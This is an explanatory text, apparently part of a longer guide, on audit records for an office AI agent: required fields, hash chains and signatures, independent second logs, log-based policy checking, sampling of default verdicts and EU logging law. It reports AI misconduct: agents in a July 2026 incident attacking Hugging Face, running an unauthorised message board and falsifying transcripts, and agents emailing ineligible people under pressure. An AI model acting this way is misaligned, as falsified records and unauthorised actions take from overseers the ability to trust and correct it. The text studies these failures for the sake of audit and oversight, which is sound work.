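For R2, the company can avoid this choice by giving each server its own limit of 25 outside emails a day. Each server can then count its own emails and refuse the twenty-sixth without a report from the other. The total cannot exceed 50, but South must stop at 25 even on a day when North sends only ten.

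## What the audit record must contain, and when it can be trusted

Separate limits on the two servers keep the office agent under 50 outside emails a day, but a customer may complain in August about an email sent in May. A reviewer then has to rely on the *audit record*, the stored account of events, checks, verdicts and responses. The record must contain enough to judge the email, and the reviewer needs a reason to believe it.

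### The entry for one email and one rule

Suppose on 12 May the agent tries to email a supplier while the service that delivers origin labels is down. The monitor can't check R3, the rule against unredacted restricted data, so the system holds the email. Eighteen minutes later a manager, Ana, reads it and releases it. The table lists each field of the audit entry for R3, with a question that a reviewer could not answer without it.

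| Field | Entry | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Email 17, draft 2, to the supplier's order desk, 14:02 | Which email, and which version of it, is this about? |
| Rule version | R3, version 4 | Did the email break the rule as it stood that day? |
| Inputs to the predicate | Agent read records 8812 and 9040; no labels received | Would a corrected predicate give a different answer? |
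| Whether the check ran | No | Did the monitor examine the email at all? |
| Verdict | Undetermined | What did the evidence support at the time? |
| Reason | Label service did not answer | Could better logging have prevented the gap? |
| Default applied | Counted as "not violated" in the daily report | How many "not violated" entries in the report rest on a check? |
| Response | Held at 14:02, sent at 14:20 | Did the email leave the company? |
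| Approver | Ana, release number 311, for draft 2 | Who let it out, and had she seen this draft? |

R1, R2 and R4 each have their own entry for the same event.

If the record states both whether a check ran and what the verdict was, a reviewer can find any "cleared" verdict that was issued without a check. The release gate that Jeon repaired, for example, had reported a pass without running all of its checks. The two fields may seem to overlap in this entry, where the verdict follows from the check not running, but a check can also run on yesterday's labels and end as undetermined.

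If the labels arrive at three o'clock, the monitor should add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged. Even if the labels show a breach, the old entry still records the evidence Ana had when she released the email.

A program that writes its entry only after sending an email may crash in between and leave no entry. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes an agent runtime that logs the request, the decision and the outcome separately and links them with a shared number. A request without an outcome then suggests that the action was interrupted. The outcome can also be unknown. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a refund whose confirmation gets lost. The refund may have gone through, so the agent should look it up before trying again. If the mail server's confirmation gets lost, the response field should likewise contain "unknown" until someone checks the server.

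Each attempt at an action also needs its own entry. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested whether the logs of several agent runtimes recorded who asked for an action, what it would affect, what the runtime decided and why. An entry for an earlier, legitimate attempt did not count. Liu's own runtime met this standard for all 18 attacks but only 21 of 25 legitimate tasks, because it logged some ordinary successes in less detail than refusals. Such a log is better evidence of violations than of compliance, because showing that an action complied requires details of the checks it passed.

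### Five things to establish

The position paper *Auditable Agents* sets out five dimensions that an agent's records must cover before a reviewer can defend a verdict on an action.

| Dimension | Reviewer's question | How the office's record could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a call to the email tool without the recipient |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits that a check blocked the first draft and the agent reworded it |
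| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It contains an approval but not the draft it covers |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that sent the email but not the one that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Any employee can edit it |

The paper gives each dimension two measures because one alone can mislead. For action recoverability, the first is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and the second is the share of their necessary fields that the record preserves. A log containing only the times of a day's 38 emails would score 100% on the first measure and very low on the second. For lifecycle coverage, the first measure is the share of phases recorded. A record missing one phase out of ten scores 90% whether that phase had one step or a thousand, so the second measure counts the missing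 steps.

The nine fields in the R3 entry contain most of the information required for the first four dimensions. Integrity depends on how the company stores the fields and who can change them.

### How one missing field can affect several rules

When a reviewer applies a rule to a record, *Auditable Agents* allows three outcomes: *comply*, *violate* and *undecidable from the record*. These correspond to the monitor's three verdicts, but the reviewer has only what the company stored. The monitor may have correctly found in May that R1, the approval rule, was satisfied. If the company kept that verdict but not the recipient or the approval, a reviewer in August can't confirm it, so R1 is undecidable from the record.

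The paper states a condition for avoiding that outcome. Let L be the record, F_π the set of fields that a rule π requires, and S_π the set of steps in the run that could help decide it. Let F̂(s; L) be the fields about step s that a reviewer can recover from L. Then

π(L) ∈ {comply, violate} ⇒ F_π ⊆ ⋃ F̂(s; L), with the union taken over all s in S_π.

If a required field is missing from every relevant step, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log contains. This follows almost immediately from what "required" means, and the paper calls it "not a deep result". It matters in practice because a log usually has one format for all its entries, so a field the designer leaves out is missing from every run, for every rule that requires it.

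*Auditable Agents* measures the effect of a missing field as the share of rules that are decidable. For the office, this share depends on which field is missing, as follows.

| Field missing from every entry | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Share decidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 75% |
| Origin labels | Yes | Yes | No | No | 50% |
| Draft that an approval covers | No | Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
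| Date and time (order still known) | Yes | No | Yes | No | 50% |
| Recipient's address | No | No | Yes | No | 25% |

Without the address, R1 and R2 are undecidable, because R1 applies only to outside emails and R2, the daily limit, counts only outside emails. R4, the rule against misleading emails, is undecidable in every row because no stored field shows whether an email is misleading.

The share is easy to inflate. *Auditable Agents* applies it only to rules that a program can check, so the office could drop R4 from the list and score 100% on a full record. A company with no rules also scores 100% under the paper's convention. The figure is therefore useful only when presented with the list of rules.

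The condition also doesn't guarantee that a rule is decidable. If only one of 38 approvals names its draft, the field appears somewhere in the record and the condition holds for R1, but a reviewer still can't judge the other 37 emails. So the company should check for the required fields email by email. Some emails need fewer fields, since an email to a colleague complies with R1 whether or not anyone approved it.

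### Gaps, delays and lost logs

*Auditable Agents* also gives evidence on whether agent software is ready for this kind of record-keeping. A scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model.

These findings don't measure auditability directly. The paper argues, plausibly, that software with such basic faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. Raw scanner counts may also overstate the number of faults. In a separate scan of the assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the same tool, automated sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as probable false positives.

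The evidence on delay is more direct. The researchers' program Aegis intercepts each tool call, applies the policy before the call runs, and keeps a signed record of the call, its output and the decision. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user of the office agent would not notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the agent that made each call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

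If the logs are missing, a reviewer may still be able to estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. One method makes this possible by slightly biasing each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, which the reviewer must have. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level attribution accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives.

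For the office, this could help establish that the agent wrote a disputed paragraph, but it couldn't show that Ana approved the email or that its data came from a restricted record. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that recovery can't restore a field that left no trace, and that its authors built all three tools and never tested them together in a complete audit. It is therefore much safer to record the fields at the time than to reconstruct them later.

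### Hash chains and signatures

A complete record is of little use if someone changed it in July. The usual protection starts with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Changing one character changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different text with the same hash. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, gives the usual formula for linking entries into a chain:

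hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

For each new entry, the logging program joins the previous entry's hash to the text of the new entry, which is written in a fixed format. It then computes the hash of the combination with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and stores the result. To verify the log, a reviewer repeats the calculation from the first entry and compares the results with the stored hashes.

Suppose someone changes the approver in entry 2 from Ana to Ben. The recalculated h₂ no longer matches the stored one, so the reviewer finds the change. If they also replace the stored h₂, h₃ no longer matches, because the program computed it from the old h₂. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards, and the altered chain will pass verification.

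A *digital signature* makes it harder to pass off a rebuilt chain as the original. The logging program signs the latest hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Someone without the private key can rebuild the chain but can't sign it. The company usually holds the key, however, and can sign a new version. To make such a rewrite detectable, it can deposit the latest hash with an outside party every night. If anyone later changes earlier entries, the chain will no longer contain the deposited hash. The deposit also reveals if someone cuts off the end of the log, which checking the chain alone would miss because a shortened chain still verifies.

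*Auditable Agents* grades a log's integrity as no protection (level 0), additions only (level 1), a hash chain (level 2) or signatures (level 3). Signing an existing log raises its level from then on but can't show that nobody changed it earlier. A signed entry can also be wrong because, as Wang observes, a signature authenticates the issuer, who may have judged badly.

### An email that never entered the log

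All of these methods protect existing entries, but they can't reveal that the agent left one out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why with two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid approvals. In the second, it also sends email c without an approval and leaves c out of its log.

| | Emails sent | Agent's log | Mail gateway's log | Every email approved? |
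|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | a, b | a, b | a, b | Yes |
| World 2 | a, b, c | a, b | a, b, c | No |

The agent's log is identical in both worlds, including every hash and signature, so a reviewer who reads only that log can't give a definite answer. The monitor had the same problem with R2 when it held the same 50 reports in two different runs. Depositing the hashes elsewhere doesn't help, because they are identical too. Numbering the events exposes reports lost on the way to a monitor, but it doesn't expose an email the agent left out of its log, because the agent can give the next number to the next event it logs.

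The reviewer can use the gateway's log to distinguish the two worlds because another program writes the log and every outside email has to pass through the gateway. The log shows only that c was sent. To establish a violation, the reviewer also needs the approval system's complete log for the relevant period, and it must contain no approval for c.

Zhao assumes that the gateway records accurately and that neither the agent nor the team running it can alter the gateway's log. In many offices one administrator can edit everything, so the second log offers little protection there if that administrator is dishonest. It would still show when the agent's software had dropped an entry by mistake.

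Zhao applies the same reasoning to a constructed case that closely resembles R1, in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email". To make this claim checkable, Zhao specifies the policy and its version, the emails and dates covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The revised claim covers only emails with attachments sent in March, and requires each to have an approval that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The table lists what a reviewer could conclude from different sets of evidence.

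| Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | Claim undecidable, since settings don't show what the agent sent |
| The agent, approval server and gateway logs agree on one email | That email complied |
| The agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the complete server log has no approval | That email broke the policy, and the claim is false |
| The agent's log names no approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost | That email is undecidable |
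| The agent's signed log lists three emails, and the gateway lists four | The fourth is undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

If the agent's own software writes "Ana" in the approver field, the entry shows only that the software wrote it. The field should contain the number of an entry in the approval system's log, such as Ana's release number, so that the reviewer can look it up. Even that entry doesn't show that Ana understood what she was approving.

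### Comparing logged actions with actual changes

Once the company has a second log, a program can compare the two in both directions. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere proposes this as a test of whether an approval gate worked. Let D be the collection of changes that actually happened during a run, and S the collection of actions that the log lists as approved and successfully carried out. Each item consists of an operation and its target, and repeated items count separately. The run passes only if

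D = S.

For the office agent, an item could be "send email to the order desk". The gateway's delivery log would supply D, and the audit record would supply S.

| Failure | Example | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed gate | The agent sends an email through a script, with no log entry | Extra item in D |
| Forged entry | The log lists an email that nobody sent | Extra item in S |
| Silent failure | The mail tool reports success but sends nothing | Extra item in S |
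| Wrong target | Ana approves an email to Smith, and it goes to Jones | Jones in D, Smith in S |

Checking only that every logged email went out would miss the script, and checking only that every delivered email has a log entry would miss the forgery. Checking both reveals a mismatch but not its cause. A forged entry and a silent failure both leave a log entry with no matching email, so someone has to investigate which it was.

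In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison of D and S passed all 5,400 clean runs and caught every fault in the other 21,600. That result was almost certain in advance because each fault made D and S unequal and the program could observe every change to the test files. A real company would have to show that its gateway log is equally complete. Metere's company also develops the software, so independent tests would be more persuasive.

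D and S can also be equal despite errors. The comparison ignores content, so an approved email to the right supplier passes even if the agent added a restricted file after the approval. Including a hash of the text and attachments in each item would catch that change. Reading a restricted record changes nothing, so the comparison can't detect a leak through a channel that neither log covers. D and S are also equal if the agent sends the email meant for Smith to Jones and the one meant for Jones to Smith.

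### What deployed agent software records

People who investigate an agent usually have only the log written by its *harness*, the software that calls tools for the language model. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept a log that allowed only additions, but the harness wrote it. The other 13 had no such log. A language model made these assessments, citing the code, and a model from a second vendor agreed on 15 of the 16.

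They then tested a hash chain on false records. In 14 runs they made a harness leave out a reply from the model, and in 14 others they made it add a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness computed it over the false record.

Omissions also happened without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The remaining entries are true and in order, so a reader has no reason to suspect a gap. Among 365 unaltered records from several harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

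Reading an audit record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers to judge the altered and original versions separately.

| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Originals judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
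| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The same three models correctly identified the fault in the software under repair in 74% to 91% of runs. They overestimated how well the record supported their answers, putting the share of their quotations backed by something besides the agent's own words 18 to 55 percentage points too high. Newer models may notice more changes, but no reader can find an omission that leaves the rest of the record consistent.

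As a remedy, Dai and colleagues placed a second log outside the harness to capture every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file that changed. A program compared this log with the harness's record in both directions. Using rules fixed before the runs, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also found real omissions in 15 of those 84, all from SWE-agent's refused calls.

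The program did worse in an earlier test. It found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 originals under the exceptions that the researchers had listed beforehand. After they read the records and added more exceptions, it flagged only one original. A company that connects a new agent should expect a similar period of adjustment before it can trust the alarms.

The second log has to cover actions as well as messages. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached either the model or the record. The message log contained the same false result, but the process log still had the failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs in which the software test had failed. The office agent's equivalent of the process log is the gateway's list of delivered emails.

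These experiments covered five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, so the detection rates may not carry over to office work. The result for the 28 false records is more general, since any program can compute a valid hash over a false entry.

### The cost of logs, and the private data in them

Published measurements suggest that keeping two full logs adds only modest expense. Dai and colleagues estimate that the second log needs to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checks. Theirs was 2.78 times the size because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. In Liu's tests, memory use grew by 7.7 megabytes over 1,000 tasks that produced about 10,000 audit entries. Staff time probably costs more, because someone has to investigate each difference between the logs.

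Privacy is the more serious objection. If the audit record contains the full text of every email and customer record the agent read, it becomes a second store of the data that R3 is supposed to protect, and more people may have access to it. *Auditable Agents* suggests recording selectively, redacting, encrypting, and storing hashes in place of content, but it does not establish which of these methods keep enough detail for an audit.

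How much to keep depends on the rules. Checking R1 requires the recipient, the hash of the draft, the approval number and the order of events, while checking R2 requires only the recipient and the time. For R3, the company can store the identifiers of the customer records, whether each was restricted, and whether redaction took place, without copying the records' contents. Zhao similarly recommends that the second log contain only the fields needed to apply the decision rule, with limits on access and retention.

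If the log stores a hash of the email Ana approved instead of its text, a reviewer can still confirm that a copy matches. A hash protects short or predictable data less well, because someone who has the hash of a six-digit customer number can try all million possibilities. The company should encrypt such values or leave them out of the log.

R4 doesn't fit this approach, because nobody can judge from a hash whether an email misled its recipient. The company can settle R4 later only if it keeps the text, which it then has to protect. It could store the emails encrypted and separately from the audit record, require a second person's consent to open one, and delete them after a fixed period. Until then, a reviewer could use the hash in the audit record to verify any email the company opened. After deletion, R4 would be permanently undecidable for emails nobody had read.

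## How reviewers use the record afterwards

A reviewer may later be able to settle R3, the rule against unredacted restricted data, as well as R4, the rule against misleading emails. In May, Ana released email 17 with R3 still undetermined. In August, a reviewer opens the entry for that email and finds that one of the two customer records listed there was restricted when Ana released the email. The email quotes a discount from that record, so it violated R3.

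The reviewer leaves the old entry unchanged and adds a new one with the verdict, the evidence, the rule version and their own name. They also correct the daily report, which had counted the email as "not violated". If the customer record had changed since May and the company had kept no earlier copy, R3 would remain undetermined.

A later verdict can also identify the cause of a breach, which a default cannot. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated an agent at a Hong Kong asset manager that was supposed to email only existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. Some of the 415 contact records were duplicates with conflicting values, and Voroshilov counted those people as ineligible because a firm must be able to show its legal basis for contacting someone. This is the opposite of the non-violation default, and under it even runs without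 any pressure on the agent contained one to five breaches. But the logged searches showed that the agent had looked for the right people and that the firm's contradictory records had caused the breaches.

### The "reduce" algorithm

A reviewer with thousands of entries needs to avoid repeating work that the log has already settled. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, describe an algorithm for this called *reduce*. It takes a log L and a policy φ, written as a logical formula, and returns a remaining policy ψ:

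reduce(L, φ) = ψ

The remaining policy, ψ, contains only what could not be decided from the log. When the log grows, the reviewer applies the algorithm to ψ. A person answers the questions that cannot be settled from any log.

The smallest statements in a formula, such as "Bob sent message M to Alice on day 11", are called *atoms*. According to the log, each atom is true, false or unknown. Some atoms are subjective, such as whether a hospital believed that a patient's death was suspicious, and these stay unknown until a person decides them. The algorithm then processes the formula using these values.

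1. It replaces an atom with *true* or *false* if the log decides it, and otherwise leaves the atom in place.
2. For "A and B" or "A or B", it reduces each part. Simple rewriting then turns "true and B" into B, and "false and B" into false.
3. For "every x that meets condition c must satisfy A", it finds each such x in the log, reduces A for each one, and joins the results with "and". It also keeps the rule for any x that a later log may add.
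4. For "some x that meets condition c satisfies A", it does the same with "or".

Without the condition c, checking a rule about every possible message would never finish, because there are infinitely many. Garg and colleagues therefore check the form of each policy in advance to make sure that a program can find a finite list of relevant cases, such as the messages a hospital sent.

One example is a rule that when people request their own information, someone in the records department must answer as soon as feasible, and within 30 days.

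| Log | What remains after the algorithm runs |
|---|---|
| Entries for days 1, 3 and 7. Alice requests her medical record on day 3. | Someone in the records department must answer Alice as soon as feasible, and by day 33. |
| The same entries, plus day 11, when Bob from the records department sends Alice message M. | M must contain her medical record, and answering on day 3 or day 7 must have been infeasible. Otherwise, another reply by day 33 must satisfy the rule. |

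The log has settled Bob's role and the 30-day limit. A human auditor must still decide whether M contains the record, whether an answer was infeasible on day 3, and whether one was infeasible on day 7. The remaining policy also covers requests from other people and any days before day 11 that a later log may reveal.

For email 17, the policy is "R1 and R2 and R3 and R4". The May log shows that the email satisfied R1, the approval rule, and R2, the daily limit, so the algorithm returns "R3 and R4". If later labels show a breach of R3, the result becomes false, and reviewers know that the email broke a rule without having to judge R4. The non-violation default would have replaced R3 with *true* in May, so the result would not have shown that R3 still needed checking when the labels arrived.

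Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, that ψ has the same truth value as φ on every later extension of the log, and that the atoms left in ψ are all ones that could not be decided from the log. The proofs assume that later logs only add information. If the company discovers that an approval entry was false, the reviewer has to start again from the original policy, because the algorithm has already replaced the corresponding atom with *true*.

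The reviewer must also know whether the log is complete. If a hospital needed a patient's consent to send a message and the log contains none, the reviewer can conclude that the hospital lacked consent only if the log is complete. The same applies to a missing approval under R1.

### How much of a privacy law a program can check

Garg and colleagues applied their method to the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US law on health information. Their formal version of its 84 clauses on disclosing information contains 881 atoms, of which 578 are subjective, so a program could decide only about a third. They estimate that modest design work, such as standard message formats, would let a program decide another 402, bringing the total to 705, or 80%.

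| Share of a clause's atoms that a program could decide after the design work | Number of clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but under 80% | 29 |
| Some, but under 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

Five of the six clauses in the last row each contain one subjective atom, so a person would have to answer only one question each time one of these clauses applied.

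These figures count atoms in the formal clauses, and Garg and colleagues had no data on how often each clause applies. A clause that hospitals use every hour therefore counts the same as one they almost never use, so human auditors' share of the work could be well above or below 20%.

*Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), the published paper on the algorithm, tests it on simulated logs and concludes that it is fast enough for practical use. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015) adapts the algorithm to encrypted logs. Auditing encrypted logs could ease the privacy problem of keeping detailed records, although a person who has to decide a subjective atom may still need to read the message.

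### Recomputing a verdict and re-running the agent

Reviewers sometimes call any repeated check a "replay", but recomputing a verdict from stored facts and running the agent again answer different questions.

| Type of replay | What the reviewer needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the verdict with the original predicate | The stored inputs and that version of the predicate | Whether the monitor applied its own check correctly |
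| Recompute it with a corrected predicate | The stored inputs, including any field the correction uses | What the verdict should have been |
| Give the model the same context again | The exact context, the same model and its settings | How the model tends to decide in that situation |
| Run the whole task again | All of this, plus the tools and data in their earlier state | How the system tends to behave, and whether a change would help |

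Once the company has corrected the R1 check that missed calendar invitations to outside guests, it can run the corrected check on the traces from May. If the log contains the calendar calls with their guests and contents, the check will find the invitations that went out without approval. If the log contains only calls to the email tool, the check can protect future messages but cannot find the invitations already sent.

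The reviewer has to distinguish a corrected predicate from a changed rule. If R1 always covered invitations and the code missed them, the May invitations violated R1. If the company extended R1 to invitations in August, the May invitations broke no rule that existed at the time. The corrected predicate should also run on emails the monitor had cleared, since a faulty check may have cleared some wrongly.

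Detailed logs let reviewers answer questions that they could not answer from a list of completed actions. Voroshilov recorded every tool call with its arguments and result and analysed the logs offline. In one set of fifteen runs, the agent's instructions stated who was eligible, and a simulated manager pressed it six times to reach more people. In all fifteen, the agent made at least one search that dropped one of the eligibility conditions, but it went on to email ineligible people in only four, according to the results table (the abstract gives two). A log of sent emails would not have shown the searches in the other eleven.

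The same fifteen runs show why a reviewer cannot establish what an agent did by running it again. The agent breached the rules in only some of the runs, although the conditions were identical. If one of the four breaches had been a real incident, a single re-run would probably have ended without a breach, and a reviewer who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the agent had followed the rules.

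Re-running the agent is useful for testing a change. When Voroshilov left the eligibility conditions out of the instructions and kept everything else the same, the agent contacted ineligible people in thirteen of fifteen runs. That result, which recomputing could not have produced, supports stating the conditions in the instructions. Re-runs need harmless tools. Voroshilov's email tool only wrote to a log, and all the addresses used a domain that cannot receive mail.

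### Estimating how often the default was wrong

Reviewers can rarely examine every entry that was treated as a non-violation by default. In *Audit Mechanisms for Privacy Protection in Healthcare Environments*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues give the example of an auditor who has $3,000 per cycle and can examine only 30 cases at $100 each. Reviewers can still estimate how often the default was wrong by examining a random sample.

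Suppose that the office has recorded R3 as "not violated" by default for 2,000 emails. A reviewer picks 100 of them at random, traces their data by hand and finds 2 violations. The estimated error rate of the default is 2/100, or 2%. Another sample of 100 might have contained none or five, so the reviewer also needs an interval. A standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, finds the highest and lowest rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If q is the true rate, the upper limit is the q at which a sample would contain two violations or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

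(1 − q)¹⁰⁰ + 100q(1 − q)⁹⁹ + 4950q²(1 − q)⁹⁸ = 0.025, so q ≈ 7.0%.

The lower limit is the q at which a sample would contain two or more only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰ − 100q(1 − q)⁹⁹ = 0.025, so q ≈ 0.24%.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The best estimate is 40 violations among the 2,000 emails, but the number could plausibly be as low as 5 or as high as 140.

This range includes the earlier threshold of about 2%, above which holding an unchecked email was cheaper than sending it. Under the same cost assumptions, if the true rate is 7%, sending costs about 5 more per email than holding. If it is 0.2%, holding costs about 1.8 more than sending. The company would therefore do better to hold such emails until it has a larger sample. A sample of 1,000 with 20 violations would narrow the interval to between 1.2% and 3.1%, which is close enough to the threshold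 that the two choices cost nearly the same.

Reviewers have to report any sampled cases they could not settle. If a reviewer finds 2 violations in a sample of 100 emails and cannot judge another 5, reporting a rate of 2% treats those 5 as compliant, which applies the non-violation default a second time. The sample contains between 2 and 7 violations, and after allowing for sampling error, the overall violation rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 14%.

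A reviewer who looks only where violations seem likely will find more of them but will overestimate the overall rate. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 emails drew on the restricted archive, and the reviewer samples 50 of these and 50 of the others. Four emails from the archive group break R3 and none from the other group does. Four out of 100 would suggest 4%, but the archive group makes up only a tenth of the emails. Weighting each group by its size gives

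(200 × 8% + 1,800 × 0%) / 2,000 = 0.8%.

Finding no problems in a sample of 50 is still compatible with a problem rate of up to about 6% in the larger group.

*Automating Audit with Policy Inference* (Bichhawat, Fredrikson and Yang, 2021) describes a program meant to reduce the number of log entries that people must examine. The program infers the most restrictive policy it can find that the log satisfies, and a person then reviews the policy. If the log contains improper actions, the inferred policy will permit them, so the reviewer has to recognise a bad rule without having read every entry it was inferred from.

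### The records of the July 2026 agent incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of a message board the agents had set up without permission (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

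| Question | What the records supported | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents were involved? | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | The data may omit a few agents |
| Why did they take part? | Their reasoning suggests they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked | AI programs did much of the reading and may have given too charitable a picture |
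| Did agents falsify their transcripts? | At least 96 transcripts contained falsified tool calls, all in small tests | More subtle changes may have escaped notice |
| Did agents delete or edit messages? | Some tried, and the investigators saw no success | Agents had administrator access before OpenAI copied the message board |

Under the non-violation default, the answer to the last two questions would have been "no serious tampering". Wijk and colleagues instead reported what they looked for, what they found, and what they could not rule out, so readers can judge how much weight to give the finding.

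On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the message board, some of which overlapped with the first set. The broader set was much better suited to questions about how the agents behaved in general.

Wijk and colleagues estimated how complete their data was by taking a random sample of 100 messages and searching the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, the data contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so they reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against exact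 times for 20 tool calls.

The investigators could not run the main model again because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. The transcripts were therefore the main evidence of its reasoning, and the investigators could not test how it would have acted in slightly different circumstances.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, most of which were far too long for three people to read, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. One analysis missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They found no case of the model lying about what it had read, but were not confident they would have detected one. A company that uses a model to review its audit records has the same problem, so people should check a random sample of the model's findings against the original entries.

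### Logging duties and missing evidence in EU law

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that writes routine emails to suppliers would probably fall outside this class.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
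| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control for the same minimum period |

Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act mainly describes what the logs are for. It lists specific contents only for certain biometric systems, so a log could probably satisfy it without recording whether each check ran or why a verdict was undetermined.

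These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, contains a default that is the opposite of assuming non-violation. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

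A person who claims compensation normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence.

Suppose an AI heating controller shuts down in winter and a customer's pipes burst. If the manufacturer has the controller's logs but refuses to disclose them, the court presumes a defect under the directive unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, whereas a non-violation default would treat the missing logs as showing no violation. The customer still has to prove the damage and its cause, although other presumptions in the directive may help.

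The disclosure duty covers evidence that the company has, so a manufacturer that lawfully deleted its logs after six months could argue that it had nothing to disclose. It would also have lost evidence for its own defence, and liability under the directive generally lasts ten years from the product's release. If the law required a product to have logging functions and it had none, the claimant has a separate ground for the presumption, because the directive's recitals treat the missing functions as a failure to meet a mandatory safety requirement.

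The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so it would not help a customer of the office agent whose only loss from a misleading email was money.

### After an irreversible act

If a customer has read another customer's restricted data, no later verdict can undo the disclosure, but the company can warn the person affected, pay compensation and repair the check. The investigation of the July incident was published more than six weeks after the period it examined, so its findings could only help people respond to the attack and prevent others.

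More frequent review can reduce the number of breaches that follow the first. If a faulty file converter causes ten breaches of R3 a week until someone notices, reviewers may find the fault after about forty breaches if they check the record monthly, or after about ten if they check it weekly. Even a daily review would come too late to stop the first email, so it cannot replace a check or a delay before sending.

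Later review is a better reason to allow an unchecked action that the company can reverse, such as moving a file to another folder, than one it can't. When the company estimates the harm H from sending an unchecked email, it should reduce the estimate only for harm that a reviewer could repair.
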